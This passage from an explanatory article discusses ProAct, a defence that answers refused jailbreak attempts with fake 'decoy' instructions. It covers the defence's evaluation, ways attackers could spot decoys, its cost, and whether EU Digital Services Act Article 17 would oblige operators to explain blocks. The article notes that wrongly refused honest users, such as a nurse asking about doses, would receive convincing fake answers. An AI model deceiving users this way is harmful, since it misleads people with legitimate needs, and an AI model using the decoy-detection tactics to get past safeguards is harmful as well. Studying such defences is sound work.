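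These tests favoured the defence in one respect, because GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the decoys and served as the attacker's judge. Zhao and colleagues partly checked this by showing 100 decoys to a judge based on the more capable GPT-5, which rated them 4.5 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request.

The tests did not include an attacker who expects decoys. Such an attacker could check whether the supposed instructions contained anything useful, or keep searching after an apparent success. Skilled attackers could probably check computer code by running it. Decoys might work best on the untrained people Anthropic's classifiers were designed to stop, since those people usually can't tell whether an answer is right.

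ProAct sends a decoy whenever the chatbot refuses, even when the refusal is wrong, so honest users can receive fake answers. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they based this on a test of whether the chatbot follows instructions about matters such as format and length, which it has little reason to refuse. They did not measure the effect on people whose legitimate questions the chatbot wrongly refuses. At a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would send fake answers to 500 of them. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose may try to use a convincing fake answer, whereas a plain refusal would lead them to look elsewhere.

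The system adds little computation to ordinary traffic. On a harmless request it reads about 374 extra tokens and writes three, far fewer than the output filter in the same comparison. On a malicious request it writes about 814 extra tokens, compared with 3,719 for the output filter.

### The duty to give reasons

The European Union limits how much some operators can hide. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online services, requires companies that store material for users to explain certain restrictions to them. They must do so when they remove or demote a user's material, or suspend payments, the account or part of the service, because they consider the material illegal or contrary to their terms. The explanation must be clear and specific, and must include the legal or contractual rule, the facts behind the decision, the ways to challenge it and, where relevant,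 the use of automated tools.

The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial material sent in high volume, such as mass spam, or removals that an authority has ordered. It also doesn't apply if the company has no electronic contact details for the user. It has no general exception for explanations that would help people evade a filter, although the statement only has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances.

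An operator under this duty can still withhold scores and thresholds, because it can name the rule without giving them. It can probably delay a ban as well, since the duty starts when the restriction takes effect. A single message for every block would not be enough. Hiding someone's posts without telling them is also a restriction, which the regulation's preamble calls "shadow banning". Random blocks are a problem because the operator would have no true reason to give.

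It is less clear whether Article 17 covers chatbots. The EU adopted the regulation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the duty applies only to services that store information users provide, at their request. An image-sharing site plainly does this. Chatbots also store conversations, and some let users publish things they have made, so parts of these services may qualify. But a filter that stops an answer withholds text the model wrote, while the article protects material the user provided. The article fits the suspension of a user's account better than a single blocked reply.

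Operators the article doesn't cover can still choose to explain their blocks. Valve is secretive about cheats, but its *Anti-cheat and Game Bans* tells game makers to warn players that an anti-cheat system exists and to explain bans clearly inside the game. A chatbot operator could name the broad rule at once and give details only after a user appeals and a person reviews the case. An honest user could wait a day for details about one wrongful block, but a program that needs 660,000 answers could not get them through appeals.
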